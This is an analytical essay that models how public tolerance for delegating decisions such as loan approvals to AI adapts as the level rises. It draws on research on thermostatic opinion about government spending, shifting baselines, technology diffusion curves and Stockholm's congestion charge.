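*Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* tests two accounts of how people's views change, using 183 attitudes and behaviours in the American General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014. In the first, people keep updating their views as circumstances change. In the second, their views settle early in life and later answers vary around a fixed disposition. The pattern was complex but somewhat closer to the second account. If that account held completely, w would be zero and the preferred level would move only as new people arrived. The threshold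 in the running example would then be 0.02 × 15, or 0.3 points a year.

The extreme case is unlikely to hold, and a panel of a few years can miss slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) contrasts this result with growing evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes shift after major life transitions. Its model allows for both an early imprint and later change, as does an anchor share between 0 and 1. Neither work estimates that share for policy preferences, let alone for delegation to AI.

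German reunification gives a rough sense of how fast people adjust. After 1990, East Germans suddenly lived under a different economic system. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, especially in older cohorts. Their preferences were converging on West German ones, but at a pace that would take one to two generations. An adaptation rate of 0.2 would close 95% of a gap in 15 years, so the German pace is much slower and nearer to that of generational replacement. The case also shows that an anchor can move. Still, attitudes to the role of the state are unusually deep, so people may adjust faster to a new way of processing loans.

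### What could keep an anchor in place

An anchor that exists only in memory weakens as people forget, move away or die. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), a researcher who worked on an early test of Pauly's idea warns that time can distort individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

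Long-term records can help keep people from mistaking recent conditions for normal ones, but they only go back to the first measurement. Scientists have sampled fish by trawl in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, in Canada, every September for 51 years, a period that covers at least two generations of fisheries scientists. According to *Substantial loss of trawlable biomass and lack of recovery*, the series can help protect them against shifting baselines if they use all of it. But commercial fishing had already changed the ecosystem before the first survey, so the earliest figure is not a natural level. Statistics on AI would have the same limit. If a series began once software already ranked most job applications, its first year would look normal.

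People also have to absorb what the records contain. Soga and Gaston note that giving people information about past conditions often has a limited and short-lived effect. They regard restoring nature as the most direct remedy, because it lets people experience the better state. The equivalent for delegation would be to keep people doing the task in some places, so that customers and new employees can compare their work with the AI's. That would cost more than publishing a table, and employers would have little reason to pay for it.

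Professional standards may hold better because newcomers have to learn them. Soga and Gaston fear that shifting baselines will lead managers to set lower conservation targets, but they acknowledge contrary evidence from British nature reserves. A study of 44 people who managed or monitored birds found no significant effect of experience on the bird numbers they thought the reserves should aim for. The sample was small, and the study does not establish the reason for the result. Such people may work from shared counts and written targets instead of their own memories. But a profession can rewrite its standards, and its members may want to once most of them have trained with AI.

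A written law is the most durable of these anchors because its wording stays the same after the people who voted for it are gone. A rule that a loan officer must review every refusal directly limits the actual level of delegation and gives people a standard for judging what banks do. Only the second effect belongs in the anchor share. It is also more fragile than the first, because loan officers can end up signing refusals without really reviewing them while the rule stays on the books. If the public has meanwhile come to prefer automatic decisions, legislators can repeal the rule without much protest.

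## What if the speed changes, or the public pushes back?

So far the actual level has risen by the same number of points every year, whether or not the public objected. Real technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and public objections sometimes lead to a law. To keep these effects separate from those of anchors, we again assume that people adapt fully, with the running example's adaptation rate of 0.2 a year and tolerance of 15 points.

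### Growth that compounds

Suppose the level grows by a fixed percentage a year instead of a fixed number of points. If AI's share of some activity starts at 2% and doubles every two years, it gains less than one point in the first year and more than nine in the eighth.

With a growth rate of g, the actual level rises by gL points a year, so the gap changes at the speed gL - aG. After a few years the gap grows at the same percentage rate as the level, which means that gG = gL - aG. Solving for G gives

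G = L × g/(a + g)

The gap therefore settles at a fixed share of the level of delegation. If g is 0.2, that share is one half, so when AI makes 40% of decisions, the public would be content with 20%.

When delegation grows by a fixed percentage each year, the gap keeps growing as long as the level does, whereas under a steady rise it levels off. The gap eventually exceeds any tolerance fixed in points unless delegation reaches 100% of the activity first. At 20% growth a year, the gap reaches 15 points when the level is about 30%, at 10% when it is about 45%, and at 5% when it is about 75%. Delegation would reach 100% before the gap reached 15 points only if growth were slower than about 3.5% a year.

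Objections also start later than the rate threshold suggests. In the example where AI's share doubles every two years, its growth passes 3 points a year, the threshold for a steady rise, after about four years. The gap takes another three years to reach 15 points. By then AI does 24% of the activity and its share is growing by more than 8 points a year, nearly three times the threshold.

Biologists have measured a similar delay in yeast. *Rate thresholds in cell signaling have functional and phenotypic consequences* (Thiemicke and Neuert, 2023) reviews experiments in which researchers raised the concentration of a stressful substance, such as salt, around the cells. When the concentration rose steadily and fast enough, the cells showed a stress response once it passed a certain level. When the rise began slowly and accelerated, the cells did not respond at that level and reacted only after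 the speed also crossed a threshold. The simple model of opinion has the same two conditions, because it predicts no objection to a rise that is smaller than θ or slower than aθ. The mechanisms have little else in common. In yeast the rate threshold depends on a particular enzyme, and cells without it responded as soon as the concentration was high enough.

### A tolerance that grows with the level

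A fixed tolerance of 15 points may be the wrong assumption for something that grows from 2% to 80%. Under Weber's law, from the psychology of perception, the smallest change a person can notice is a roughly constant proportion of the starting level. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 can just tell 1,000 from 1,020. If tolerance works like this, θ = κL, where L is the actual level and κ is the fraction of L by which people let it exceed the level they prefer.

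The gap and the tolerance then grow together, and a threshold returns. The gap stays within the tolerance if g/(a + g) is no larger than κ, which gives a threshold growth rate of

g* = aκ/(1 - κ)

If a = 0.2 and κ = 0.25, the threshold g* is 6.7% a year, a rate that doubles the level in a little over ten years. If people measure the excess against the level they prefer instead of the actual one, so that θ = κN, the threshold is aκ, or 5% a year. Both formulas are derived here from the adjustment rule, and the value of κ is only illustrative.

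Under proportional tolerance, the public could object even when AI's share is very small. In the example where the level doubles every two years, the gap would exceed a quarter of the level within the first year, when AI does less than 3% of the activity and hardly anyone would campaign against it. More plausibly, the public would ignore small shares and apply something like a proportional rule to larger ones.

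Weber's law also describes what people notice, and they may notice many changes they don't mind. It doesn't settle whether they would judge a change against AI's share of decisions or the human share. When AI's share of loan decisions goes from 90% to 95%, it grows by about 6%, but the share left to people halves. At that stage, a tolerance of a quarter of AI's share would be over 22 percentage points, while a tolerance of a quarter of the human share would be at most 2.5. People who care about the share left to humans could therefore object most strongly when that share is nearly gone.

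### Growth that levels off

No share can grow by a fixed percentage for ever. Most innovations that succeed follow an S-curve, in which growth speeds up until the level is halfway to its ceiling and then slows down. The usual formula is the logistic curve, whose speed is

dL/dt = gL(1 - L/K)

Here K is the ceiling and g is now the initial growth rate. The speed peaks at gK/4, when the level is K/2.

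If the peak speed is no higher than aθ, the public never objects, because adaptation at a gap of θ removes at least as much as the fastest year adds. Ashwin and colleagues prove the general form of this guarantee. They found no equally simple converse. A peak above aθ doesn't always provoke objections, because it may pass before the gap grows beyond θ.

Suppose AI will eventually make 80% of loan decisions. Growth then peaks at 3 points a year or less if g is at most 0.15. People who study the spread of technology usually measure the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which is 4.39/g years on a logistic curve, or about 29 years or more here. Calculating the gap year by year gives a slightly looser limit: a spread of about 26 years, with a peak of 3.4 points a year, just keeps the gap below 15.

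Growth of 15% a year with no ceiling produces a gap of 15 points by the time the level is about 35, but growth that starts at 15% and levels off at 80 never produces a gap that large. Data from the early years would look almost identical in the two cases.

The table gives the results for several speeds, all calculated from the model with a ceiling of 80%.

| Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Peak speed, points a year | Largest gap | Level when the gap reaches 15 | Years the gap stays above 15 |
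|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | no limit | 80 | 80 | 8.4 |
| 12 years | 7.3 | 27 | 25 | 11.8 |
| 22 years | 4.0 | 17 | 38 | 8.9 |
| 29 years | 3.0 | 14 | never | 0 |
| 41 years | 2.1 | 10 | never | 0 |

Two of these speeds come from history. *Time for a Change* (Grübler, 1996) measured how long innovations in the United States took to go from 10% to 90% of their final extent. In a sample of 265 technologies and social changes, the average was 41 years, and the most common durations were between 15 and 30 years. Cars took only twelve years to replace horses on American roads, perhaps because both had working lives of about ten to twelve years. Networks that people had to build took longer, with canals taking 31 years, railways 55 and surfaced roads 64.

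With a ceiling of 80% and the running example's values, most changes in Grübler's most common range would meet opposition, but the average change would not. This depends heavily on the ceiling, because the shortest spread that avoids opposition takes about 1.1K/(aθ) years. An innovation that levels off at 40% of an activity needs only about 15 years. Grübler measured only successful innovations, but most inventions never spread, and some of those may have failed because people objected to them.

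### How long the public keeps objecting

If the actual level of delegation jumps from zero to 80% overnight and stays there, the gap stays above 15 points for only 8.4 years. If a correction takes longer than that to organise, draft and pass, people will have stopped pressing for it by then, even though AI still makes all the decisions they objected to.

A somewhat slower change can leave the public more time to object than an overnight jump. At the speed at which cars replaced horses, the gap stays above the tolerance for nearly twelve years, because the change keeps adding to it while people adapt. A correction can also prevent more of the change, because AI makes only 25% of the decisions when objections begin, and 55 of the 80 points are still to come. After an overnight jump, a law can only undo the change, which usually means taking away something that firms and customers have come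 to rely on.

Opposition can spread quickly. In 1830 English farm workers in the Captain Swing movement destroyed threshing machines, and Grübler found that the attacks also followed an S-curve, going from 10% to 90% of their total in about two weeks. If people could organise that fast without telephones, legislation is more likely than public opposition to be the slow part of a modern correction.

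### When the correction slows the change

A public that presses for a correction usually gets something short of a ban. Suppose that every point by which the gap exceeds the tolerance takes c points a year off the growth of the actual level. While the gap is above θ,

dL/dt = r - c(G - θ)

The gap stops widening when this speed equals aG, the speed at which people adapt. It then stands at

G = (r + cθ)/(a + c)

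and the actual level goes on rising at a times that gap. With r at 5 points a year and c at 0.5, the gap settles at about 17.9 points and growth slows from 5 to about 3.6 points a year.

Strengthening the response slows growth by less and less. With c at 2, growth slows to 3.2 points a year. Even with an unlimited c, when the gap cannot rise above 15, growth continues at aθ, or 3 points a year. A rise of 60 points takes 12 years with no correction, about 14 with c at 0.5, and about 17 with the strongest correction possible.

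The correction eases whenever the gap falls back to the tolerance. People's preferred level is then still 15 points below the actual level, so it keeps rising by 3 points a year as they adapt. This allows another 3 points of growth each year without resistance, and lenders who want to grow faster will use it. Even the strongest correction therefore only holds the actual level 15 points above the rising preferred level. Under full adaptation, aθ is both the fastest speed that provokes no objection and the slowest speed to which objections of this kind can hold a change that its backers want to make faster. This is a new derivation from the equations above, and no source tests it on real opinion.

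Management writers have described the same structure in words. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals* describes how organisations can close the gap between a goal and their performance by improving performance or lowering the goal. Lowering the goal works at once, while improvement takes time, so under constant pressure the goal tends to slip. A company that once found an eight-week delivery delay intolerable may come to treat it as the target. Kim's *Systems Archetypes at a Glance* credits the pattern to Peter Senge's book *The Fifth Discipline*. Neither work includes a tolerance or calculates a speed. Also, someone in a company decides to lower the goal, whereas a public's preferred level can change without a decision.

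A lag in perception, unlike a lag in preferences, delays the public's objections without preventing them, whatever the speed of change. *Optimal control policies for evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback* (2018) models a population whose opinion about the state of its environment follows the true state at a fixed rate, using the same equation as adaptation. People in the model respond to past conditions, but what they want does not change. If the public in the running example had a fixed preference and learned about AI use with an average lag of five years, a rise of 2 points a year would draw objections after about 12 years instead of 7.5.

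When the gap crosses the tolerance in the feedback model, the change slows and the gap settles at a new level, without any tipping. Mathematicians found a related problem with the fixed tipping radius that Ashwin and colleagues used. According to *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021), some systems drift out of the radius without any critical transition, and the definition has since changed. Likewise, a gap above 15 points means that people are pressing for a correction, but they may not get a large one.

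### What would break the result

A correction can hold average growth below aθ if it continues after the gap has returned to the tolerance. Suppose legislators freeze the level when the gap reaches 15 points and lift the freeze only when the gap has fallen to 5. The freeze lasts about 5.5 years. Growth at 5 points a year then brings the gap back to 15 in about 3.5 years, and the cycle repeats. Growth over the whole cycle averages 1.9 points a year. Household thermostats also switch on and off at different readings. Legislators who respond late can have a similar effect by accident, because they may still be tightening the rules after the gap has shrunk.

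A correction can also reverse the change. At 5 points a year, the public's preferred level of AI has risen by only 8 points when objections begin. Returning to the starting level would leave the public with 8 points less AI than it had come to prefer, which is well within its tolerance. The longer the reversal takes, the more the public would miss what it lost.

A fixed legal limit stops growth whatever the gap is. If the law lets AI make no more than 40% of loan decisions, the level stays at 40% even when the public would accept 50%. But people also adapt to the limit. Once they are content with 40%, nobody presses to keep the limit, and a repeal followed by an overnight jump to 54% would meet no opposition.

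Whether a limit lasts therefore depends on who can change it. The Systems Thinker argues that goals drift less when they come from outside the system under pressure. Its example is the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law, which set targets for the American federal deficit and imposed automatic spending cuts if the government missed them. By 1990 Senator Rudman himself was suggesting that Congress could change the targets, as long as the change came with a major deficit reduction.

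The result also fails if adaptation is incomplete. If a fifth of the preferred level is anchored, the strongest possible correction holds growth to a(θ - 0.2S) points a year, where S is the total rise so far. Growth slows as S rises and stops at 75 points, or at 30 points if half of the preferred level is anchored. A weaker correction may never stop growth. With c at 0.5 and a fifth anchored, growth would stop only after 125 points, more than any share can rise.

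The model also treats the correction as pure resistance, but opposition can make a technology more acceptable. Grübler argues that objections weed out versions society won't sustain and push developers to improve the rest, which helps the improved versions spread further. In the model's terms, a rule that made AI loan decisions fairer or easier to appeal would directly raise the preferred level of delegation. Delegation could then rise faster than aθ with less objection than before.

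### Accidents and bad years

Real opinion also fluctuates. Ashwin and colleagues distinguish tipping caused by speed from tipping caused by random disturbances, and note that real systems can combine them. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) covers the two acting together. For opinion, the margin that matters is the tolerance minus the settled gap, or θ - r/a. At 1 point a year, the settled gap is 5 points and the margin is 10. At 2 points a year, the margin is 5.

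Suppose news and moods randomly shift the gap each year, with a standard deviation of 3 points. At a speed of 2 points a year, the gap then exceeds the tolerance in about one year in twenty and has about a 77% chance of doing so at least once in 30 years. At 1 point a year, that chance is about 1%. These figures treat each year as independent, but bad years tend to cluster, so the true chance of at least one crossing would be somewhat lower. With this noise, objections become steadily more likely over a range of speeds instead of starting at a sharp threshold.

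A visible accident can have the same effect in one day. It may make people think that AI makes more decisions than they had thought, or it may lower the level they accept. Either way, the gap they perceive widens. If the trend has produced a gap of 10 points and an accident adds 8, the gap becomes 18 and people press for a correction. If the trend had been half as fast, the same accident would have brought the gap to only 13, and people would not have pressed for one.

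The effect of an accident fades over time. If people return to their old habits at the usual rate, the gap falls back below 15 after a little over two years. If they forget as quickly as news coverage fades, it may take a few months. A response that only slows growth while the gap is above the tolerance would lower the trend by less than two points in total. Accidents therefore affect the long-run level mainly when they lead to a rule that stays in place after the public is no longer angry.

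Political scientists call such accidents focusing events. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and asked why some of them changed policy and others did not. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes how a sudden, harmful event can reveal a policy failure, mobilise people and open a "window of opportunity" for change. Surminski and co-authors studied New York City's climate adaptation policies after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and found that how far such an event prompts action may depend heavily on earlier planning and on how much the organisations involved can do. The emergency also takes up officials' time. If the gap stays open for two years, a proposal already drafted has a much better chance than one started after the accident.

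The perceived gap can also widen when nothing unusual has happened. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 people the climate history of an invented town from 1939 to 2019. Some saw a graph of average winter temperatures and others a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year, with equally strong trends in both. People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. In a second experiment, 73% of the lake group thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of the temperature group, although both trends were gradual. The difference held up in replications and with real lake and temperature records.

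Those experiments measured how serious a change seemed, not what people wanted done about it. The same effect could still occur with delegation to AI. A bank could report its delegation to customers as a percentage that rises slightly each year, or as a yearly yes or no on whether a person still reviews every refusal. The yes-or-no report could make a slow change look sudden and provoke objections to a rise that would otherwise have stayed below the threshold.

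## Does the public's preferred level follow actual policy?

Every threshold so far depends on the assumption that people's preferred level moves toward the actual level. The longest-running evidence concerns American government spending, because budgets record the actual level each year and pollsters regularly ask whether it is too high or too low. Researchers infer the preferred level from the budgets and the poll answers, but several different processes can produce the same answers.

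### How much growth keeps opinion steady

For defence, Wlezien had 15 yearly observations, from 1977 to 1991. He related each year's change in net support for more spending to the percentage growth in appropriations, the money Congress votes, after inflation. To allow for the Soviet threat, he controlled for the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it. When that figure was not changing, his estimate was

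change in net support = 11.53 - 2.70 × (percentage growth in appropriations)

Each extra percentage point of growth in defence appropriations lowered net support for further increases by 2.7 points, as the thermostatic model predicts. The constant, 11.53, implies that net support would have risen by 11.5 points a year if Congress had frozen the defence budget. To keep net support level, Congress had to raise appropriations by 4.3% a year (11.53/2.70).

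Growth of 2% a year would therefore have raised net support for more by 6.1 points a year, leaving the public less and less satisfied. Growth of 6% would have lowered net support by 4.7 points a year, until people wanted cuts.

Wlezien fitted a similar equation to five social programmes: big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. Pooling 15 years of opinion on each gave 75 observations. People responded to the total voted for the five programmes, but not reliably to the amounts for most individual programmes. With controls for economic expectations and the perceived need for defence, the constant was 1.38 and the coefficient on growth was 0.17, so the break-even growth rate was 8.1% a year. The table shows what the two equations imply.

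| Growth in appropriations, % a year | Yearly change in net support, defence | Yearly change in net support, social programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +11.5 | +1.4 |
| 2 | +6.1 | +1.0 |
| 4.3 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 6 | -4.7 | +0.4 |
| 8.1 | -10.3 | 0 |
| 10 | -15.5 | -0.3 |

The social figure is uncertain. Without the control for defence, the social equation gives a break-even rate of 10.9%. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the two estimates in each equation as independent, gives a range of about 2 to 6% for the defence rate and about 2 to 15% for the social rate.

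The estimated reaction to defence budgets is much more robust than the break-even rate. When Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years with the largest increases, the coefficient only fell from 2.70 to 2.46. Officials following opinion could not explain the reaction either, because they would vote more money when people wanted more, which would make the reaction look weaker than it is. Most of the reaction already showed in polls taken just after Congress made its decision. The political scientists Hartley and Russett had found no reaction, partly, in Wlezien's view, because they averaged all the polls in a year and so mixed answers given before and after the decision.

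The public reacted about fifteen times as strongly to a 1% rise in defence appropriations as to a 1% rise in social appropriations. Wlezien thinks this is because people get less news about social budgets, and better-educated people did react more strongly to those budgets. Fast adaptation would also weaken the measured reaction, because a rise in the public's preferred level within the same year would cancel part of it. But this adaptation would not obviously explain why better-educated people reacted more.

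### A preferred level that rises by itself

The break-even growth rate is a rate threshold, but it differs from r* = aθ. Under the adjustment rule, the preferred level rises because the actual level is above it. In Wlezien's equations it rises by a steady amount each year whatever Congress does. If we call this amount the drift, d, in points a year, and suppose that people don't adapt at all, the opinion gap changes at the speed

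dG/dt = r - d

If the actual level rises faster than the drift, the gap keeps growing by the same amount every year. The tolerance then affects only how long people take to object. If the actual level rises more slowly than the drift, the gap turns negative and people ask for more.

Suppose the preferred level drifts up by 3 points a year, the same as the threshold in the running example. If the actual level rises by 5 points a year, the gap between the two reaches 15 points after 7.5 years, 25 after 12.5 and 60 after 30. Under adaptation, the gap reached 15 points after only 4.6 years but never passed 25. If the actual level rises by only 1 point a year, an adapting public ends up feeling mildly that there is too much delegation, with a gap of 5 points, whereas a drifting public feels after ten years that there is far too little, with a gap of -20.

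People may drift and adapt at once, so that dN/dt = d + a(L - N). The gap then levels off at (r - d)/a, and the rate threshold becomes

r* = d + aθ

A drift of 1 point a year would raise the threshold in the running example from 3 points a year to 4. This follows from the equations, and none of the spending studies tests it.

The cause of the drift matters because if it stops, the drift may stop too. Wlezien suggested "income effects", meaning that people who grow richer want more of most things, including public services, but he did not test this. He also noted that the preferred level was rising faster than the economy, which cannot go on for long. If people wanted 8.1% more social spending every year, they would want twice as much after nine years and about 22 times as much after forty.

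### Forty years of welfare spending

The record on welfare suggests a slower drift over a longer period. Americans' answers to survey questions about welfare hardly changed over some forty years while spending rose. Wlezien and Soroka (2019), in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, set out to explain why the public did not turn against the increases.

By the 1995 estimate for social programmes, answers would have stayed level only if spending had grown by 8.1% a year. If it had grown by, say, 3% a year, net support would have risen by about 0.9 points a year, or 35 points in forty years. The comparison is loose because the estimate covers five programmes, of which welfare is only one. Still, growth of 8.1% a year would have multiplied spending 22-fold in forty years, which can hardly have happened. Either the drift was probably weaker over the whole period than between 1977 and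 1991, or the earlier estimate was too high.

The public's answers held steady while spending rose, which means that the preferred level rose too. Wlezien and Soroka tested whether changes in the population's make-up or the economy explained the rise. Demographics explained little of the movement over time, and the economy explained a lot. Some economic conditions raised support in good times and others in bad times. In their models, economic growth accounts for most of the rise in the preferred level, and preferences would have risen further if income inequality had not also increased.

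Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, later extended the approach to four programmes: education, the environment, health and welfare. They asked why support for more spending tends to rise and fall on all four together. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, slightly more than half of the variation in support between 1973 and 2019 was common to the four. The preferred levels might move together, for example because the economy affects them all, or the budgets might move together, with people reacting to each one separately. People might also react to social spending as a whole, or to the president's party.

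They found support for three of these explanations. When the economy grew, people wanted more social spending. When total social spending rose by 100 billion dollars at 2012 prices, net support for more spending fell by a little over 2 points in the same year, while spending on the particular programme had no reliable separate effect. A Democratic president lowered net support by about 3 points even if the budget did not change, the same estimated effect as nearly 150 billion dollars of extra social spending. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in preferences over time.

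Education was an exception, because neither the economy nor spending reliably moved opinion on it. The preferred level there may have depended on something else. On welfare, there were also hints that people reacted to the budget itself.

### Issues on which opinion does not push back

*The Dynamics of Public Opinion* gives the president's party a larger role and suggests that few people follow budgets. It argues that people infer whether government is doing more or less from which party holds the White House, and that they are usually right.

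The same four political scientists, Coggins and Stimson among them, tested the idea in an earlier paper, *Beyond the Thermostat*. They used 364 survey questions to build 66 series of American opinion on particular policies, then measured how far opinion moved each year towards or away from the president's party. A thermostatic public should move away from the president's party.

| Kind of issue | Series tested | Series that moved away from the president's party |
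|---|---|---|
| The parties consistently disagree, as on tax, health and defence | 21 | 20, about half of them significantly |
| The parties disagree rarely or briefly, as on space, science and Social Security | 10 | 4, none significantly |
| Equal rights for black Americans, women and gay people | 3 | 1, not significantly |

The movement was slow on most issues. On taxation it averaged about 0.7 points a year, so a president serving eight years could expect opinion to move against his party by 5 to 6 points. On defence it averaged 2.4 points a year. Coggins and colleagues admit that they sorted the issues partly by judgement, and they present the results as an illustration of a pattern, not a formal test. The later book narrowed the data to 27 series of at least 40 years each.

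These results overlap with the spending studies. Education shows no thermostatic response in either, and Wlezien likewise found no reliable response on crime or space. Soroka and Wlezien argue that people respond on issues they consider important. Coggins and colleagues reply that Americans care a great deal about Social Security and crime but show no thermostatic response on them, so the response must depend on regular disagreement between the parties. Yet party cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect of total social spending shrank by only about an eighth when Van Hauwaert and colleagues added the president's party to their model.

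If people judge policy mainly by who is in power, slow change can escape notice in another way. Suppose spending rises steadily under both parties. The public thinks government is doing too much under Democrats and too little under Republicans, and these complaints cancel out over the years while spending keeps rising. This can happen even if nobody's preferred level changes. Faster increases would not provoke a response either, unless people began to notice the spending itself.

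On the equality issues, opinion moved in one direction for decades under presidents of both parties. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* attributes this trend to people changing their minds and to younger generations replacing older ones. It argues that policy changed in response and that the new policies then reinforced the trend. The reinforcement would be a form of adaptation, but in this account opinion started moving before policy did.

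The book also notes that on the other issues, average opinion after fifty years is roughly where it started. The working paper explains such cycles with a simple model in which no one's absolute preference changes. On a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), Democrats always set policy at 30 and Republicans at 70, and the parties alternate in power. People whose preferences lie between the two want less government under Democrats and more under Republicans, so opinion cycles around a stable average. In that model, steady average answers reflect steady preferences. But welfare spending did not return to its starting point, so steady answers on that issue imply that the preferred level rose.

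### Adaptation and its rivals

When policy and the public's preferred level rise together, people may be adapting to the policy they get, officials may be responding to what people increasingly want, or something else may be raising both. Economic growth, for example, may lead people to want more public services while also bringing in more tax to pay for them.

The estimates described earlier suggest that American officials follow opinion to some extent, but Wlezien thought they followed it only partly. Support for social spending drifted down through the 1970s and up through the 1980s, and he argued that it would have settled much faster if officials had responded only to opinion.

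The spending studies strongly support economic growth as an explanation for changes in the preferred level, but their method makes growth hard to distinguish from adaptation. Nobody observes the preferred level, so researchers use economic conditions to stand in for it. In the data of Van Hauwaert and colleagues, the size of the economy and total social spending have a correlation of 0.95, so only about a tenth of the variation in one is independent of the other. If the economy had no effect on preferences and people simply got used to past spending, the model could still show that growth raises support for spending, as it did, because past spending rose almost in step with the economy. Wlezien and Soroka's attribution of the higher preferred level to growth has a similar problem. Growth may well be the main cause, but these models don't rule out adaptation.

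The direction of complaints gives a partial check on whether the public adapts to actual policy. Under the adjustment rule, the preferred level rises only when the actual level is above it, so more people must be saying "too much" than "too little". When the public wants more than it has, adaptation lowers the preferred level. In 1980, for example, Americans wanted much more defence spending, so getting used to the existing budget would have made them want less. If the preferred level rose while most complaints were of "too little", something other than adaptation raised it.

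Steady poll answers are consistent with both adaptation and drift. In every row of the table below, the actual level rises by 2 points a year, the gap stays at 10 points, and the tolerance is 15 points, so the polls would look the same.

| Adaptation rate, per year | Drift, points a year | Gap | Rate threshold, points a year | Years until half of a sudden extra gap has faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
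| 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 10 | 2.25 | 13.9 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 | never |

If the rise sped up to 2.7 points a year, only the public with an adaptation rate of 0.2 would never object. The polls taken while the rise was 2 points a year would not show this.

A sudden policy change would reveal the difference. Suppose the actual level jumps by 20 points and then resumes its earlier trend. If people adapt at a rate of 0.2 a year, the extra gap shrinks to about 7 points after five years and under 3 after ten. If people drift without adapting, or if economic growth alone moves preferences, the preferred level keeps rising at its old speed and the extra gap stays at 20 points. The gap may also close because officials follow opinion and reverse the jump, so researchers have to track policy as well as polls.

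The spending data contain few jumps of this kind. The closest is the rise in defence appropriations in the early 1980s, but attitudes to the Soviet Union were also changing then, and Wlezien found that these strongly affect the preferred level. His model assumed that every influence on net support lasts until something else changes it, and he reported that separate analyses supported this assumption. That is evidence against fast adaptation, although 15 yearly observations can hardly distinguish a lasting effect from one that fades over a decade.

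Longer series suggest the opposite. With data up to 2019, Van Hauwaert and colleagues found evidence that preferences on the environment, health and welfare are stationary, meaning that they tend to return to a stable average after a disturbance. Adaptation would produce that pattern, but so would officials who correct their course, or an economy that happens to raise the public's preferred level about as fast as spending grows. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a policy that changed suddenly for reasons other than public demand and then stayed in place.

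## How fast do preferred levels adjust, and how large a gap do people tolerate?

A sudden policy change that the public had not asked for, and that then stayed in place, could show adaptation. Stockholm's congestion charge comes close to this. The city began charging drivers to enter and leave its centre in January 2006, when two thirds of residents with an opinion opposed the idea. Researchers surveyed residents before the change and for years afterwards.

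A case like this can yield a value for the adaptation rate, a, that is somewhat useful elsewhere, because a is a fraction per year regardless of the gap's units. The tolerance, θ, is harder to apply to other cases because it is measured in points on one activity's scale.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) explains how Stockholm's congestion charge was introduced despite public opposition. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised that there would be no road tolls. The Social Democrats then needed the Green party's support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging in return. The trial started in January 2006, and the authorities switched the charges off before a referendum that September. In the referendum, 53% of valid votes favoured keeping the charges,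 and the authorities brought them back in 2007.

Six surveys asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The table excludes "don't know" answers. The last column shows opposition minus the 32% who were still opposed in 2011, which is treated as a floor.

| Survey | Years since the charge began | For, % | Against, % | Opposition above the 2011 level, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
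| 2004 | not yet begun | 43 | 57 | 25 |
| 2005, just before the start | 0 | 34 | 66 | 34 |
| April 2006 | 0.3 | 53 | 47 | 15 |
| December 2007 | 1.9 | 65 | 35 | 3 |
| 2010 | over 4 | 67 | 33 | 1 |
| 2011 | over 5 | 68 | 32 | 0 |

A gap that closes at the rate a shrinks by a factor of e^(-at) in t years, so a = ln(size at the start/size at the end)/t. Between the start of the trial and December 2007, the excess opposition fell from 34 points to 3, which gives

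a = ln(34/3)/1.9 = 1.3 per year

At that rate, half of a gap disappears in just over six months. The first four months alone give a faster rate, ln(34/15)/0.33, or about 2.5.

These rates describe only the people who came round. Opposition fell from 66% to 32% in five years, so if everyone would eventually come round at one steady rate, a would be ln(66/32)/5, or 0.14. But that rate fits the surveys badly, since it would have left 63% of people opposed in April 2006, when the actual figure was 47%. It looks more like about half of the opponents adapted quickly and the rest hardly adapted.

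Even for the people who did come round, 1.3 is a rough figure. The 2007 survey covered only the city, where support ran about 3 points higher than in the county as a whole, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 0.9. The charge was also off for at least a year between the 2006 and 2007 surveys, so support kept rising while nobody was paying. The estimate also uses the share of opponents in place of the size of the gap, but this matters little. If people's preferences follow a bell curve, converting each percentage into a position on the curve gives 1.2. Selection is a bigger problem, because a city whose residents stay hostile may scrap its charge before six years of surveys can show slow adaptation.

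Support fell from 43% to 34% before anyone had paid the charge, and it fell most among people who did not expect to pay it. They were reacting to a charge they expected to be introduced, as in the version of the model where the public compares the future level with today's preference.

Majority opposition lasted less than four months after the charge began. Opponents had proposed the referendum, confident of winning, and they probably would have won if the vote had been held when support for the charge was 34%. But politicians scheduled it for after the trial, and by then the majority had changed sides, so the date of the vote may have decided the result.

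### Did people get used to the charge or learn that it worked?

Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30 to 50%. If people changed their minds because they saw this, the Stockholm rate measures how fast opinion responds to visible benefits, and it is weak evidence about changes that bring none. The transport researcher Goodwin had proposed this explanation for road charges in general, arguing that support falls as the details emerge and rises once the scheme produces benefits.

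Eliasson found little evidence that support for the charge rose because people came to believe it reduced congestion. That belief rose only slightly when the charge began. It did not change between 2006 and 2007, while support rose by 12 points. By 2010 it had fallen back to about its 2004 level, but support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Self-interest doesn't explain the change either, since support rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who paid the charge often.

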